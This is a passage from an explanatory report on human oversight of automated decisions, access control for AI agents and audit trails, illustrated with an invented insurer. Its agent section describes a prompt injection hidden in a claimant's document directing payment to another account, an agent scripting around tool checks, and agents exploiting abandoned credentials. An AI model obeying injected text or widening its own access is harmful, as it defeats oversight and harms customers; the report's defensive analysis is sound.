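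In a joint comment on the proposal in January, the EDPB (the board of European data protection authorities) and the EDPS supported simpler rules but asked lawmakers to minimise delays and consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). By contrast, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the reform gives the EU more time but leaves the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

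The argument about standards is fairly convincing for Articles 12 and 14, because engineers need to know what kind of log or stop button will satisfy a regulator. It is much less convincing for the duty to appoint competent overseers, since a bank doesn't need a European standard to train its loan officers and let them reverse a refusal. Lawmakers could have kept that duty on its original date, but they postponed it along with almost everything else.

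### When a person's part is too slight

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them and is based solely on automated processing, including profiling. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a general prohibition, so it protects people even if they never object. Organisations can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When they rely on the contract or on consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

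Refusing an insurance claim probably has a legal effect, since the customer may have a contractual right to the money. The insurer can therefore either automate refusals under one of the exceptions and offer the safeguards, or involve a person in every refusal so that Article 22 doesn't apply. The second option tempts insurers to add a reviewer who doesn't actually review the claims.

In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the system's output without actually influencing the result, the authorities still regard the decision as solely automated.

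The Court of Justice widened the scope of Article 22 in December 2023 with its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked the agency to explain her score and delete some of her data. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the lender chose whether to lend. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

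Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's legal protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to. The judgment also matters to companies that sell AI systems to other businesses. If the insurer bought fraud scores from a supplier and its reviewers refused nearly every claim with a high score, the supplier itself might be making decisions under Article 22. The Court did not say what percentage of decisions must follow a score for a business to be "drawing strongly" on it.

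The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment (C-203/22), from February 2025, deals with what an organisation must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be acceptable. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

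To give such an explanation, a company has to know which data it used and what the system did with them. A customer may ask for one well after six months, so a company that keeps its logs only for the AI Act's minimum retention period could lack the records it needs to meet its GDPR duties.

### Uber and Ola drivers

Several drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber replied that two members of a specialist team had to agree before it closed an account, and in 2021 the district court accepted that this was enough human involvement. The court of appeal disagreed in April 2023 and regarded the human involvement as little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications its staff had or how they assessed the cases, and it had not spoken to the drivers before deciding.

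Uber's process, as the company described it, sounds stricter than most. Two people had to agree to close an account, and they could apparently have kept it open. The process failed on appeal largely because there was not enough evidence that the reviewers had exercised judgement. Better records might have provided that evidence.

In a separate 2021 ruling, the district court found that there was no human intervention when Ola, another ride-hailing company, deducted money from drivers' earnings for invalid trips. The court ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind those deductions, and the court of appeal later required it to disclose more about its automated scoring.

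### Whether Article 22 has changed

Regulation 2026/1744 amends the AI Act and two product safety laws, so it did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, in a separate package on data law. The proposal would let companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026), a February report from a society of technology lawyers, still describes the package as a proposal, and the campaign group Liberties said in mid-2026 that it was moving slowly. The original wording of Article 22 therefore appears to remain in force.

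### The tests in the UK, California and Colorado

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the result. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but it lets ministers specify cases that do or don't qualify.

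Failing the test also matters less in the UK than in the EU. British organisations can now automate most significant decisions, as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law remains stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

California has the most precise definition of human involvement. The state's privacy agency regulates technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses already using it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If one of these is missing, the business must notify people in advance and, with some exceptions, let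 them opt out. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, jobs and healthcare, but not insurance.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of high-risk systems. Legislators postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain adverse results and let people correct wrong data. It also lets people ask for meaningful human review of an adverse result where that is commercially reasonable. A Colorado company can therefore make decisions automatically and bring in a reviewer only if someone asks.

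### Three reviewers at the insurer

Suppose the insurer's agent drafts a refusal and a reviewer has to sign it. One reviewer can read the whole file and comment, but her account doesn't let her change the result. Another can change any result but has never done so. A third can also change results, but she sees only a score of 87 out of 100 for how likely the claim is to be invalid, not the customer's documents. The table shows how each test would apply if the law in question covered household claims. Its entries are informed interpretations, since no court has ruled on these exact facts.

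| Test | May not change the result | May change it but never does | Sees only the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Fails, as she can't override the system | Probably passes on paper | Doubtful, as she may be unable to interpret the score or notice errors |
| GDPR Article 22, with the authorities' guidelines | Solely automated | Solely automated if she has no actual influence | Probably solely automated, as she can't consider the relevant data |
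| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Almost certainly solely automated | Unclear without evidence of how she reviews | Probably solely automated, especially if profiling produced the score |
| California's rules | No human involvement | Depends on whether she analyses the file | No human involvement, as she lacks other relevant information |

The first reviewer is the easiest case. She lacks the authority that a reviewer needs under the AI Act, the European guidelines and California's definition, and a British court is unlikely to call her involvement meaningful. The insurer can fix the problem quickly by changing her role's permissions.

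The third reviewer lacks information. California's rules are clearest on this because they require her to analyse other relevant information as well as the output. The AI Act is vaguer. It requires that she be able to interpret the output correctly, and a provider might argue that a short guide to the scores is enough. But a guide wouldn't tell her that the agent had overlooked the plumber's report.

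The second reviewer is the hardest to judge because it depends on what she does. Approving everything would be reasonable if the agent were almost never wrong. But the insurer's agent proposes 1,800 refusals a week, and if 2% of them are wrong, as with its claims overall, 36 customers are wrongly refused each week, or nearly 1,900 a year. If the whole team had reversed none of these refusals, it would be difficult to argue that the reviewers had any influence.

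The European guidelines and the appeal ruling against Uber address reviewers' conduct most directly. California's test also covers conduct, since it depends on whether the reviewer analysed the information, but a reviewer who studies every file and always agrees would pass. The AI Act mainly covers what overseers can do and whether they are qualified, so the insurer could satisfy Article 14 with a well-designed override button even if nobody ever used it.

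### Whether any test sets a number

None of these laws specifies what share of decisions a person must review, how long a review must take or how often reviewers should disagree with the system. Only the rule on biometric matches sets a number of reviewers, which is two. Canada's federal government uses impact levels to determine which decisions need human involvement, but these levels also don't specify how carefully a person must review a decision.

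In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) studied 37 UK and EU policy documents on AI in public services and found the same gap. The documents generally expect testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to organisations. In an experiment by Yorke, eight setups of one language model sorted 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic with about equal accuracy, between 68.2% and 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight, under which any answer with a score below 0.99 would go to a person.

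The rule flagged 0.9% of answers under one setup and 41.0% under another. Part of the difference comes from how the software extracted the scores, which were not reliable estimates of whether an answer was right. Even so, two organisations could adopt the same written rule and get very different amounts of review. For the insurer's 10,000 weekly claims, those percentages would mean 90 or 4,100 reviews, and its ten reviewers have time for 3,000.

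## Setting permissions for staff and for AI agents

A rule that sends an AI system's uncertain answers to a person depends on a threshold, which is usually a software setting. At an insurer, anyone who can edit that setting can cut the reviewers' work from thousands of claims a week to a few dozen without changing the written policy. The insurer therefore needs to decide who may edit the setting and who must approve the change.

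### The role-based model

When Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) proposed role-based access control, two methods were already established. Under mandatory access control, which suited military secrets, the system compares security labels on people and files. Under discretionary access control, an individual user, typically the owner, decides who else may open a file. Ferraiolo and Kuhn argued that many companies and civilian agencies should not rely mainly on the discretionary method. A claims clerk, for example, works with customers' files but has no right to decide who else sees them.

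Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, set the idea out formally. Their basic model has users, roles, permissions and sessions. A permission is approval to do a particular thing to a particular kind of object, such as reading household claims. A session is a period of work in which a user switches on some or all of her roles. One list, UA, pairs users with roles, and another, PA, pairs permissions with roles. For any session *s*:

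- roles(*s*) ⊆ { *r* : (user(*s*), *r*) ∈ UA }
- permissions(*s*) = { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ PA for some *r* in roles(*s*) }

A user can activate only the roles assigned to her, and she can then do whatever any active role allows. When someone changes jobs, an administrator edits the user-to-role assignments (UA) but not the permission-to-role assignments (PA). This saves work because a role's permissions change more slowly than its membership, according to a NIST study that Sandhu and colleagues cite.

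Sessions help with least privilege. A team leader with a role that lets her release large payments can leave it switched off while she reads ordinary files, so a mistake during that work can't send money.

Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. If "team leader" sits above "claims reviewer", every team leader can sign refusals without the administrator listing that permission twice. Mathematically, the hierarchy is a partial order, so two different roles can't each be senior to the other.

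Separation of duties can be static or dynamic. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines the static form as a pair (role set, *n*), where no user may hold *n* or more of the roles in the set. If the set is developer, model owner and risk owner, setting *n* to 2 prevents anyone from holding more than one of these roles. Setting it to 3 would allow one person to be both model owner and risk owner, who could then change a threshold and approve their own change.

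The dynamic form of separation of duties lets someone hold two conflicting roles but not use them in the same session. An employee might register phone claims in the morning and review claims in the afternoon. This rule alone would not stop her from registering a false claim, logging out, logging back in as a reviewer and approving it. To prevent that, the claims system has to compare the reviewer's name with the name of whoever registered the claim. Sandhu and colleagues treat control over such sequences of steps as outside the role-based model, though other software can add it.

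Role hierarchies can accidentally undo separation of duties. If the insurer's IT department creates a "director" role that inherits every other role, one person can both change a threshold and approve the change. Under the 2001 proposal, conflict checks include inherited roles, which would catch this. According to NIST, US standards bodies adopted the role-based model in 2004 as INCITS 359.

### Roles at the insurer

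The insurer might define six roles for its claims agent. The model owner looks after the agent's settings and test results on behalf of the head of household claims, who owns the deployment.

| Role | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Developer | Edit the agent's code and instructions, and test them on invented claims |
| Model owner | Release tested versions, and enter new decision thresholds, which take effect only after approval |
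| Claims reviewer | Read claims, sign or change refusals, and release payments above €5,000 |
| Risk owner | Approve or reject new thresholds, tools and permissions |
| Auditor | Read claims, settings and logs |
| Agent | Read claims and policies, ask customers for documents, and send payments and refusals to a checkpoint |

Some pairs of actions must never be open to the same person or system.

| Forbidden pair of actions | Roles to keep apart |
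|---|---|
| Changing a decision threshold and approving that change | Model owner and risk owner |
| Writing the agent's code and releasing it | Developer and model owner |
| Building a new tool for the agent and approving its use | Developer and risk owner |
| Drafting a refusal and signing it | Agent and claims reviewer |
| Using a permission and widening it | Agent and risk owner |
| Doing any of this work and auditing it | Auditor and every other role |

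Keeping people out of conflicting roles isn't enough if a role has the wrong permissions. An administrator could mistakenly give the model owner role the "approve threshold" permission, and model owners could then approve their own changes while holding only one role. Sandhu and colleagues suggest also limiting each sensitive permission to only one of the conflicting roles.

An administrator who can edit roles is also a risk, because she can give herself any of them. Sandhu and colleagues put the power to edit roles into separate administrative roles, and an organisation can bar people who hold those roles from ordinary work. The insurer's access administrator could then make someone a reviewer but could not sign a refusal herself. Very small companies may not have enough people for this, and might ask a director or an outside accountant to approve role changes instead.

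### What an assistant may search

Many companies give staff an assistant that answers questions from internal documents. In most cases it uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches an index for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. To build the index, the software needs a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and the easiest one to set up can read everything.

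Suppose the insurer's index contains 40,000 documents, of which a claims reviewer may open 6,000. She asks the assistant whether her team will get a pay rise this year. If the software searches with its own permissions instead of hers, it may find a draft redundancy plan that she may not open, and the model may summarise it for her. This leak requires no attacker, and the reviewer may not realise that she was not meant to see the plan. Everyone else who uses the assistant would have the same access, whatever their role.

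Applying the user's permissions during the search keeps passages she can't open from reaching the model. Telling the model to keep staff matters confidential wouldn't enforce those permissions. The search also has to use current permissions. Some systems copy each document's permissions into the index to make searches faster. If the personnel department restricts a file at 9 a.m. and the index updates at midnight, the assistant can reveal the file to people who no longer have access for another 15 hours.

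Even a perfect filter does not solve the harder problem of deciding whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the concept paper for a NIST project on agents. For example, a reviewer might be allowed to see which loss adjuster handled each claim and, separately, which claims went to the fraud team. An assistant that combined the two lists could reveal to her that the company suspects a particular adjuster. The NIST project may not help much with assistants that only search and answer, because its proposed scope excludes retrieval-augmented generation.

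### Why agents strain fixed roles

In their 1996 model, Sandhu and colleagues defined a user as a human being, but mentioned that the idea could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". An administrator who writes a role for a clerk, or for an ordinary program, knows roughly what the holder will do with it. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argue that this is not true of AI agents, because an agent chooses its own requests and revises its plan as it works, so nobody can list those requests when granting the role.

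*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to write a report. It can process approved records locally, or it can retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Both plans may produce a good report. The task doesn't require the outside plan's permissions, even if that plan can't work without all of them.

They therefore want the agent to apply least privilege from the moment it chooses a plan. The agent should look for a good enough plan that requires only the permissions it already has for the task, and ask for more only if it finds none. To translate a plumber's report from Portuguese, for example, the insurer's agent could use the company's own translation software or upload the report to a public website. It should use the company's software, because only the website would require permission to send customers'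 data outside the company.

Asking a person every time would lead to the routine approvals that the World Economic Forum warns about. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, raises the same concern about agents that constantly request access.

An agent also reads material that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document or web page, hoping the model will follow them. A claimant could add a line in white text to a plumber's report telling the agent to pay a different bank account. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that helps an agent choose within its permissions and information that would widen them. A trusted staff directory can supply the email address of a recipient the user has already approved, but a document the agent reads can't add a new recipient. The insurer applies the same principle by having its payment system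 reject any payment to changed bank details, even if the model follows the hidden instructions.

Sources disagree about how new these problems are. NIST's post describes many of them as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades", such as shared passwords and overly broad access. But Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that existing systems are insufficient because they don't properly handle agents that pass tasks to other agents, or permissions that should change with circumstances. The two positions are fairly close, since NIST expects its standards to evolve, and Ibrahim and Li designed their method to work on top of a company's existing rules. For an insurer with one agent and one payment system, existing identity management advice probably covers most of the risk, but it covers much less once that agent passes tasks to other agents.

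### Attributes, task credentials and tool checks

Attribute-based access control bases each decision on facts about the user, the data, the action and the circumstances. The insurer could let reviewers open a claim only if it comes from their own region and wasn't made by a family member. Booth and colleagues list an attribute-based standard, Next Generation Access Control, among those the NIST project may use, partly because it can update its policies in response to events.

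A task-scoped credential gives an agent permission for one job and then expires. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes going further by tying each agent's short-lived identity to a signature of its current code and model. Systems would check the identity before every critical operation, so an agent would lose access if someone tampered with it.

Companies can also put software between the agent and its tools to inspect every call. Zhou and Zhang describe one such system, Progent, which checks each call and its details against a policy and requires approval before the policy can become more permissive.

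| Method | Example at the insurer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute-based rules | Pay only if the policy is active and the claim comes from the user's region | Wrong or outdated attributes; permitted requests that add up to something forbidden |
| Task-scoped, expiring credentials | Write notes on claim 4471 for the next ten minutes | A scope that is too wide because nobody knew the steps; misuse before expiry; work already in a queue |
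| Checks on each tool call | Block payments above €500 or to a new account | Effects that the tool's description leaves out; actions by another route |

Tool checks can miss changes in what a tool does. Suppose the agent has a tool that formats letters, and its supplier changes it to send the text to an outside server. The tool's name and inputs stay the same, so the check passes and customers' data leaves the company. Zhou and Zhang suggest a written "effect contract" for each tool, listing what it may read, send and change. The company would reassess the contract whenever the tool changed, though the contract helps only if it is accurate.

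An agent that can run commands may also bypass the check by writing a script that contacts the payment system directly. The insurer can prevent this by making the payment system reject requests that lack a valid credential, or by blocking the agent's network access to everything except the checking software.

### The intersection rule

When an agent acts for a user, it should be able to use only the permissions that both it and the user hold. If *A* is the agent's set of permissions and *U* is the user's, the agent works with the intersection, *A* ∩ *U*.

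Suppose the insurer gives its staff an assistant, separate from the agent that processes claims. The assistant is allowed to read claims, write notes and make payments of up to €500. A trainee who is only allowed to read claims and write notes asks it to pay an emergency plumber €300.

- *A* = { read claims, write notes, pay up to €500 }
- *U* = { read claims, write notes }
- *A* ∩ *U* = { read claims, write notes }

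When an AI assistant makes a payment for an employee, the lower of their two limits applies. The assistant may not pay a €300 plumber's bill for an employee whose limit is below €300, even though the amount is within its own limit. A team leader who may pay up to €5,000 could have the assistant pay that bill, but she would have to pay an €800 bill herself because it exceeds the assistant's limit.

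If the payment system checked only the assistant's account, it would find a valid account with a €500 limit and pay. The trainee would have used a permission that nobody gave her. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more authority than its user misuses that authority on the user's behalf. Wei and Xiong expect the problem to become more common as agents pass tasks to one another.

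Ibrahim and Li include a version of the rule in their requirements, saying that a system should check every action against both the agent's own identity and the delegated authority it holds at the time of the request. If the insurer removes the team leader's payment role at noon, the assistant should be unable to pay on her behalf at 12:05.

The rule can be too strict if a company defines permissions too broadly. An employee who asks Dayos's agent for a new password presumably can't use the administrator's tools, so a simple intersection of permissions would block the reset. The company needs a narrower permission, "reset your own password", that it can give to everyone.

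The insurer's main claims agent raises a different problem because it runs all day without a user. For *U*, the authority in section C of the agent's profile is a better choice than everything the head of household claims may do, which includes far more than assessing claims. The deployment owner and the risk owner both approved the section C authority for this purpose.

The intersection also applies to one action at a time, so it doesn't enforce a shared limit. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises one purchase. The user's agent delegates the purchase to two other agents, each with permission to buy one item, and together they buy two. The insurer could have the same problem if two assistants worked on one leak with a total budget of €500. Its payment system should check the remaining budget and reserve the money in a single step before paying. If one assistant has reserved €400,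 the other can reserve at most €100, even if both asked at the same moment.

### One action from login to revocation

Agents can use standards that companies already have. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password, and OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is. Booth and colleagues note that both are used by the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets AI systems find and use outside tools and data. The steps below show how the insurer might use these standards when a reviewer asks the assistant to add a note to claim 4471.

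1. The reviewer logs in. The company's identity service checks her password and a code from her phone, and issues an identity token, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant proves its own identity with a separate cryptographic credential and asks an authorisation server for permission to act for her.
3. The server applies the intersection rule and issues an access token. The token identifies both the reviewer and the assistant, covers only notes on claim 4471, works only with the claims system and expires after ten minutes.
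4. The assistant calls the tool for writing notes and presents the token.
5. The claims system checks the token's signature, expiry time, intended recipient and permitted action. It then saves the note and records who acted for whom.
6. The reviewer cancels the task after four minutes, and the authorisation server revokes the token.

A restriction can be lost between steps 3 and 5 because many tokens contain only a broad label such as "write notes". The claims system could check such a token correctly and still let the assistant write on any claim. Zhou and Zhang give a similar example in which a user permits the agent to send one summary to one person, but the token grants a general permission to "send mail". NIST's post points to an extension of OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a token carry more precise limits.

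Token theft is the main danger at step 4, because anyone who copies an ordinary access token can use it. Another extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, requires the caller to prove that it also holds a secret key, so a copied token is useless by itself. NIST criticises the common practice of giving agents long-lived keys for whole services. People often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

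Revocation at step 6 may not take effect immediately. A claims system that checks every token with the authorisation server will reject this one at once, but a system that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it for the six minutes left before it expires. That delay is tolerable for a note but less so for a payment. A key with no expiry date would keep working until someone deleted it.

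If the assistant delegates part of the job to another agent, that agent needs its own token with narrower permissions. Ibrahim and Li consider OAuth a poor fit for long chains of delegation, because each link adds another token and a token's contents can't change after the server issues it. They propose storing each delegation as a condition, such as "valid only inside the company network", that the system checks at every request.

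In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that the guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. They apply to cloud systems in general, so an organisation can follow them without waiting for rules on AI agents.

### Actions that outlive their approval

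Revoking a token doesn't cancel work that another system has already accepted. Suppose a team leader asks the assistant at 5 p.m. to pay a €400 claim, and the payment system queues the payment for midnight. At 5.10 p.m. she realises the claim is a duplicate and cancels the task. The assistant stops and the server revokes its token, but the payment system doesn't check the token again, so the money goes out at midnight.

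Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a way to withdraw an agent's authorisation while it is still working. Every service that can carry out an action installs a "fence", after which it rejects anything that depends on the withdrawn authorisation. It must also account for whatever it accepted before the fence. If a service can't confirm its state, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't turn it into a success. The method doesn't affect work that someone else has independently authorised, so cancelling one team leader's task wouldn't stop payments her colleagues had authorised.

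Zhu and Wang tested this on a small set of scenarios without real outside services, and all 17 outcomes matched what they expected. The late action went through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that withdrew the authorisation without a fence. It was blocked in two runs with a fence, in a third that involved a restart and in a fourth that involved a leftover process. This is decent evidence that the logic works, but it doesn't show whether the insurer's bank or software suppliers would install fences. A company that can't get them can at least have its own payment system recheck, just before midnight, that the approval still stands.

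Timeouts cause a related problem. When a payment request gets no reply, ordinary software usually repeats it with the same reference number, and the bank ignores the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead change its plan. If it splits the €400 into two payments of €200 with new reference numbers, the customer could receive €800. Until the bank confirms what happened to the original request, the insurer should count the €400 as spent.

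### What has a track record and what is only proposed

Roles, OAuth and expiring tokens have been in use for many years, unlike most of what has been designed specifically for agents. A white paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, with Tobin South as lead editor, proposes a framework for authenticated and auditable delegation to agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST in March that people and agents expect more detailed control than organisations have implemented. One of its community groups had called in October 2025 for deeper work on the subject.

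The NIST project is still at the planning stage. The February concept paper includes some very basic questions, such as how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to tie an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a session at a November conference. He still described the demonstration of agent identity and authorisation as planned. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), summarises the comments and says that a draft project description will follow.

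Industry broadly agrees on how AI agents' access should be controlled. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a separate NIST inquiry, in which companies such as Okta and Cloudflare asked for unique agent credentials, limited authorisation and revocation at machine speed. These requirements are sensible, although some of the companies sell identity products and would benefit if NIST adopted them. The agreement also doesn't show that any product meets the requirements.

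Adoption of MCP has outpaced its security. Wei and Xiong cite a May 2026 measurement of 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet, of which about 41%, or more than 3,200, offered tools without any authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. Some of the open servers may offer only public information, and the measurement excludes servers inside company networks. Even so, the figures are a good reason not to assume that a tool is secure just because it uses a standard protocol.

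Wei and Xiong give five formal results for their proposed model, each of which depends on a stated assumption, such as accurate descriptions of what tools do. They compared the model with 55 recent systems and found none that covered all five of its parts, but they haven't measured how it performs in operation. Ibrahim and Li prove properties of their method and measure how much it slows down access checks on large synthetic examples. Neither the proofs nor the measurements show how many harmful actions the method would prevent in a real company.

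A more useful test would give the same agent the same tasks under a fixed role and under narrower task permissions, and count the forbidden actions still possible and the legitimate ones the system blocked in each case. Zhou and Zhang argue for measuring what an agent could have done as well as what it did, because an agent that behaves well during a test may still have permission to empty an account.

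### Ordinary ways that permissions go wrong

Many failures, such as having too many roles, have little to do with advanced agents. If the insurer creates a separate role for each combination of six jobs, four kinds of insurance and five regions, it has 120 roles. Adding three payment limits makes 360. An administrator who can't tell them apart may copy an existing employee's roles to each new employee, including any the existing employee no longer needs. The insurer could instead keep the six job roles and use attributes for the kind of insurance, region and payment limit. NIST has worked on combining roles and attributes in this way.

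Another mistake is failing to withdraw permissions. A developer who becomes the risk owner but keeps her old role can approve her own code. If the system enforces static separation of duties, it will block the new role until someone removes the old one. Otherwise the company depends on periodic access reviews to catch the conflict. Forgotten accounts are more dangerous when a company uses agents. NIST warns that an agent pursuing a goal may find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access.

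Letting agents share staff accounts may be the most damaging practice, because it undermines the other rules. NIST reports that giving agents a person's login details has quickly become common. The agent then has all of that person's permissions, with no separate set of its own to limit them.

Giving the agent its own account solves this but can undermine separation of duties. Sandhu and colleagues warned in 1996 that this separation breaks down if one person has two user identifiers, and an agent that follows a person's instructions is close to being a second identifier for that person. A risk owner could tell her agent to enter a lower threshold and then approve the change from her own account, and the system would record two different users. To prevent this, the insurer's systems have to treat an agent and the person it acts for as the same party whenever they check for duties that one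 person may not combine.

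## Building an audit trail that can reconstruct a decision

The insurer can treat an agent and its user as one party only if it has a record of whom the agent was acting for. It needs similar records when a customer complains months after a decision.

Suppose a customer claims €3,400 for water damage in March 2026. The insurer's AI agent proposes a refusal because the policy doesn't cover leaks that develop slowly, and a reviewer signs it. In September the customer appeals, pointing out that her plumber's report describes a sudden burst. An investigator at the insurer has to find out how both the agent and the reviewer missed this.

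### From an investigator's questions to a record

The investigator will want to know what the insurer decided, on what data, with which version of the system and under whose authority. She will also ask who reviewed the decision, what that person saw and what happened afterwards. Answering each question requires specific fields in the record. The insurer's full record for the claim, filed under D-5208, is below, with entries invented for this example.

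| Question | Fields | Entry for D-5208 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the insurer decide? | Decision, amount, stated ground, time | Refuse €3,400 for water damage. Ground: "gradual leak". Proposed 9 March 2026, 10:14 |
| On what data? | Every input the agent received, with its version; anything it failed to get | Claim form; policy wording 2025-2; plumber's report, page 1 of 2. The document reader failed on page 2 |
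| With which version? | Exact model, instructions, tools and settings | Model build of 12 January; instructions version 31; document reader 4.2 |
| Under whose authority? | Agent's identity, its user if any, the permission it relied on | Claims agent's own account; no user; authorization profile version 7, which allows refusals only through a checkpoint |
| Who reviewed it? | Reviewer, role at the time, action, reasons, time spent | Reviewer 6, claims reviewer. Opened 10:51:20, signed unchanged 10:52:30. No reasons given |
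| What did the reviewer see? | Copy of the screen's contents; documents opened | Agent's summary and page 1 of the report. No warning about page 2. Original report not opened |
| What followed? | Actions, effects, appeals, corrections | Letter sent 9 March. Appeal 14 September. Reversed 2 October. €3,400 paid 5 October |

With this record, the investigator can find in minutes that the plumber described the burst on page 2, that this page never reached the agent, and that the reviewer saw the same incomplete version. If the record had contained only a link to the customer's file, she would have opened the complete report and probably concluded that the agent had misread it. She can also search for every other refusal in which the document reader failed on a page, to find customers who were wrongly refused but never appealed.

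The last row is easy to leave out because the software that makes a decision has usually finished before the decision has any consequences. Darapaneni and colleagues include it in what they call decision–action lineage, a chain that runs from the source data through the decision to the action, its effects and any feedback. The chain has one entry for each handoff between agents. The record is therefore a set of linked entries written at different times. When the insurer reverses the refusal in October, it adds an entry and leaves the March entries unchanged.

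### Telemetry, decision records and governance records

The word "log" can refer to several kinds of record that an organisation should keep separate. Operational telemetry records how the software is running, such as response times, error counts and the amount of text a model processed. Engineers use it to fix faults, and they often keep only a sample to save money. If the insurer kept telemetry for one run in twenty, the chance that it had none for this claim would be 95%.

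Every consequential decision needs a record like the one above. Recording only a sample would not work because nobody knows in advance which customers will appeal.

Governance records cover changes people make to what the system may do, such as approving new thresholds and tools, changing roles, and releasing new versions. The decision record for D-5208 shows that the agent was using version 31 of its instructions. From the governance records, the investigator might learn that the model owner released version 31 on 2 March, and that under it the agent was supposed to continue when a page failed to convert, instead of asking the customer for another copy as under version 30. In testing, the agent using version 31 had matched the known answer on 98.4% of 2,000 past claims, which met the insurer's 98% threshold, but all of those claims had complete documents.

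Without governance records, an investigator can also misread trends. If someone lowers the threshold for sending uncertain cases to a person, the number of reviews falls, and a manager who sees only the decision records might think the agent has become more confident.

Connecting these kinds of record seems to be a weak point. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies on putting responsible-AI principles into practice in working systems. It found that existing methods rarely link signals from the running system to the origins of its data and models, and to the people accountable for it. Many of the studies proposed a design or prototype, and fewer tested one in realistic conditions, so the review is better evidence about research than about what companies do.

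### One identifier across many systems

The entries for D-5208 come from at least five systems: the agent, the document reader, the policy database, the review screen and the software that sends letters. The investigator can link them using a shared identifier, which the claims system creates when the agent starts work and every later request carries. Each system logs this shared identifier, along with one for the individual call and another for the call that triggered it. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild a tree with the agent's run at the top and each tool call beneath the step that caused it.

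If one system drops the identifier, the investigator has to match entries by time, which is unreliable when two claims are in progress at once or when two servers' clocks differ by a few seconds. If an outside supplier refuses to carry the insurer's identifier, the insurer can store the supplier's reference number beside its own.

Companies can also have identifiers that nobody else understands. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans* describes such a case in Drupal, open-source software for running websites. Drupal's AI tools linked the calls of an agent and its sub-agents through prefixes that nobody had documented or was responsible for. Every program that displayed the trail had to decode the prefixes itself, and one update introduced a prefix that none of those programs could read yet. Drupal's developers propose replacing the prefixes with a standard conversation identifier.

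A conversation identifier isn't always enough, though. A reviewer might discuss a dozen claims with the insurer's assistant in one conversation, and work on one claim might span several conversations. The insurer needs an identifier for each decision as well.

### What the logging standards cover

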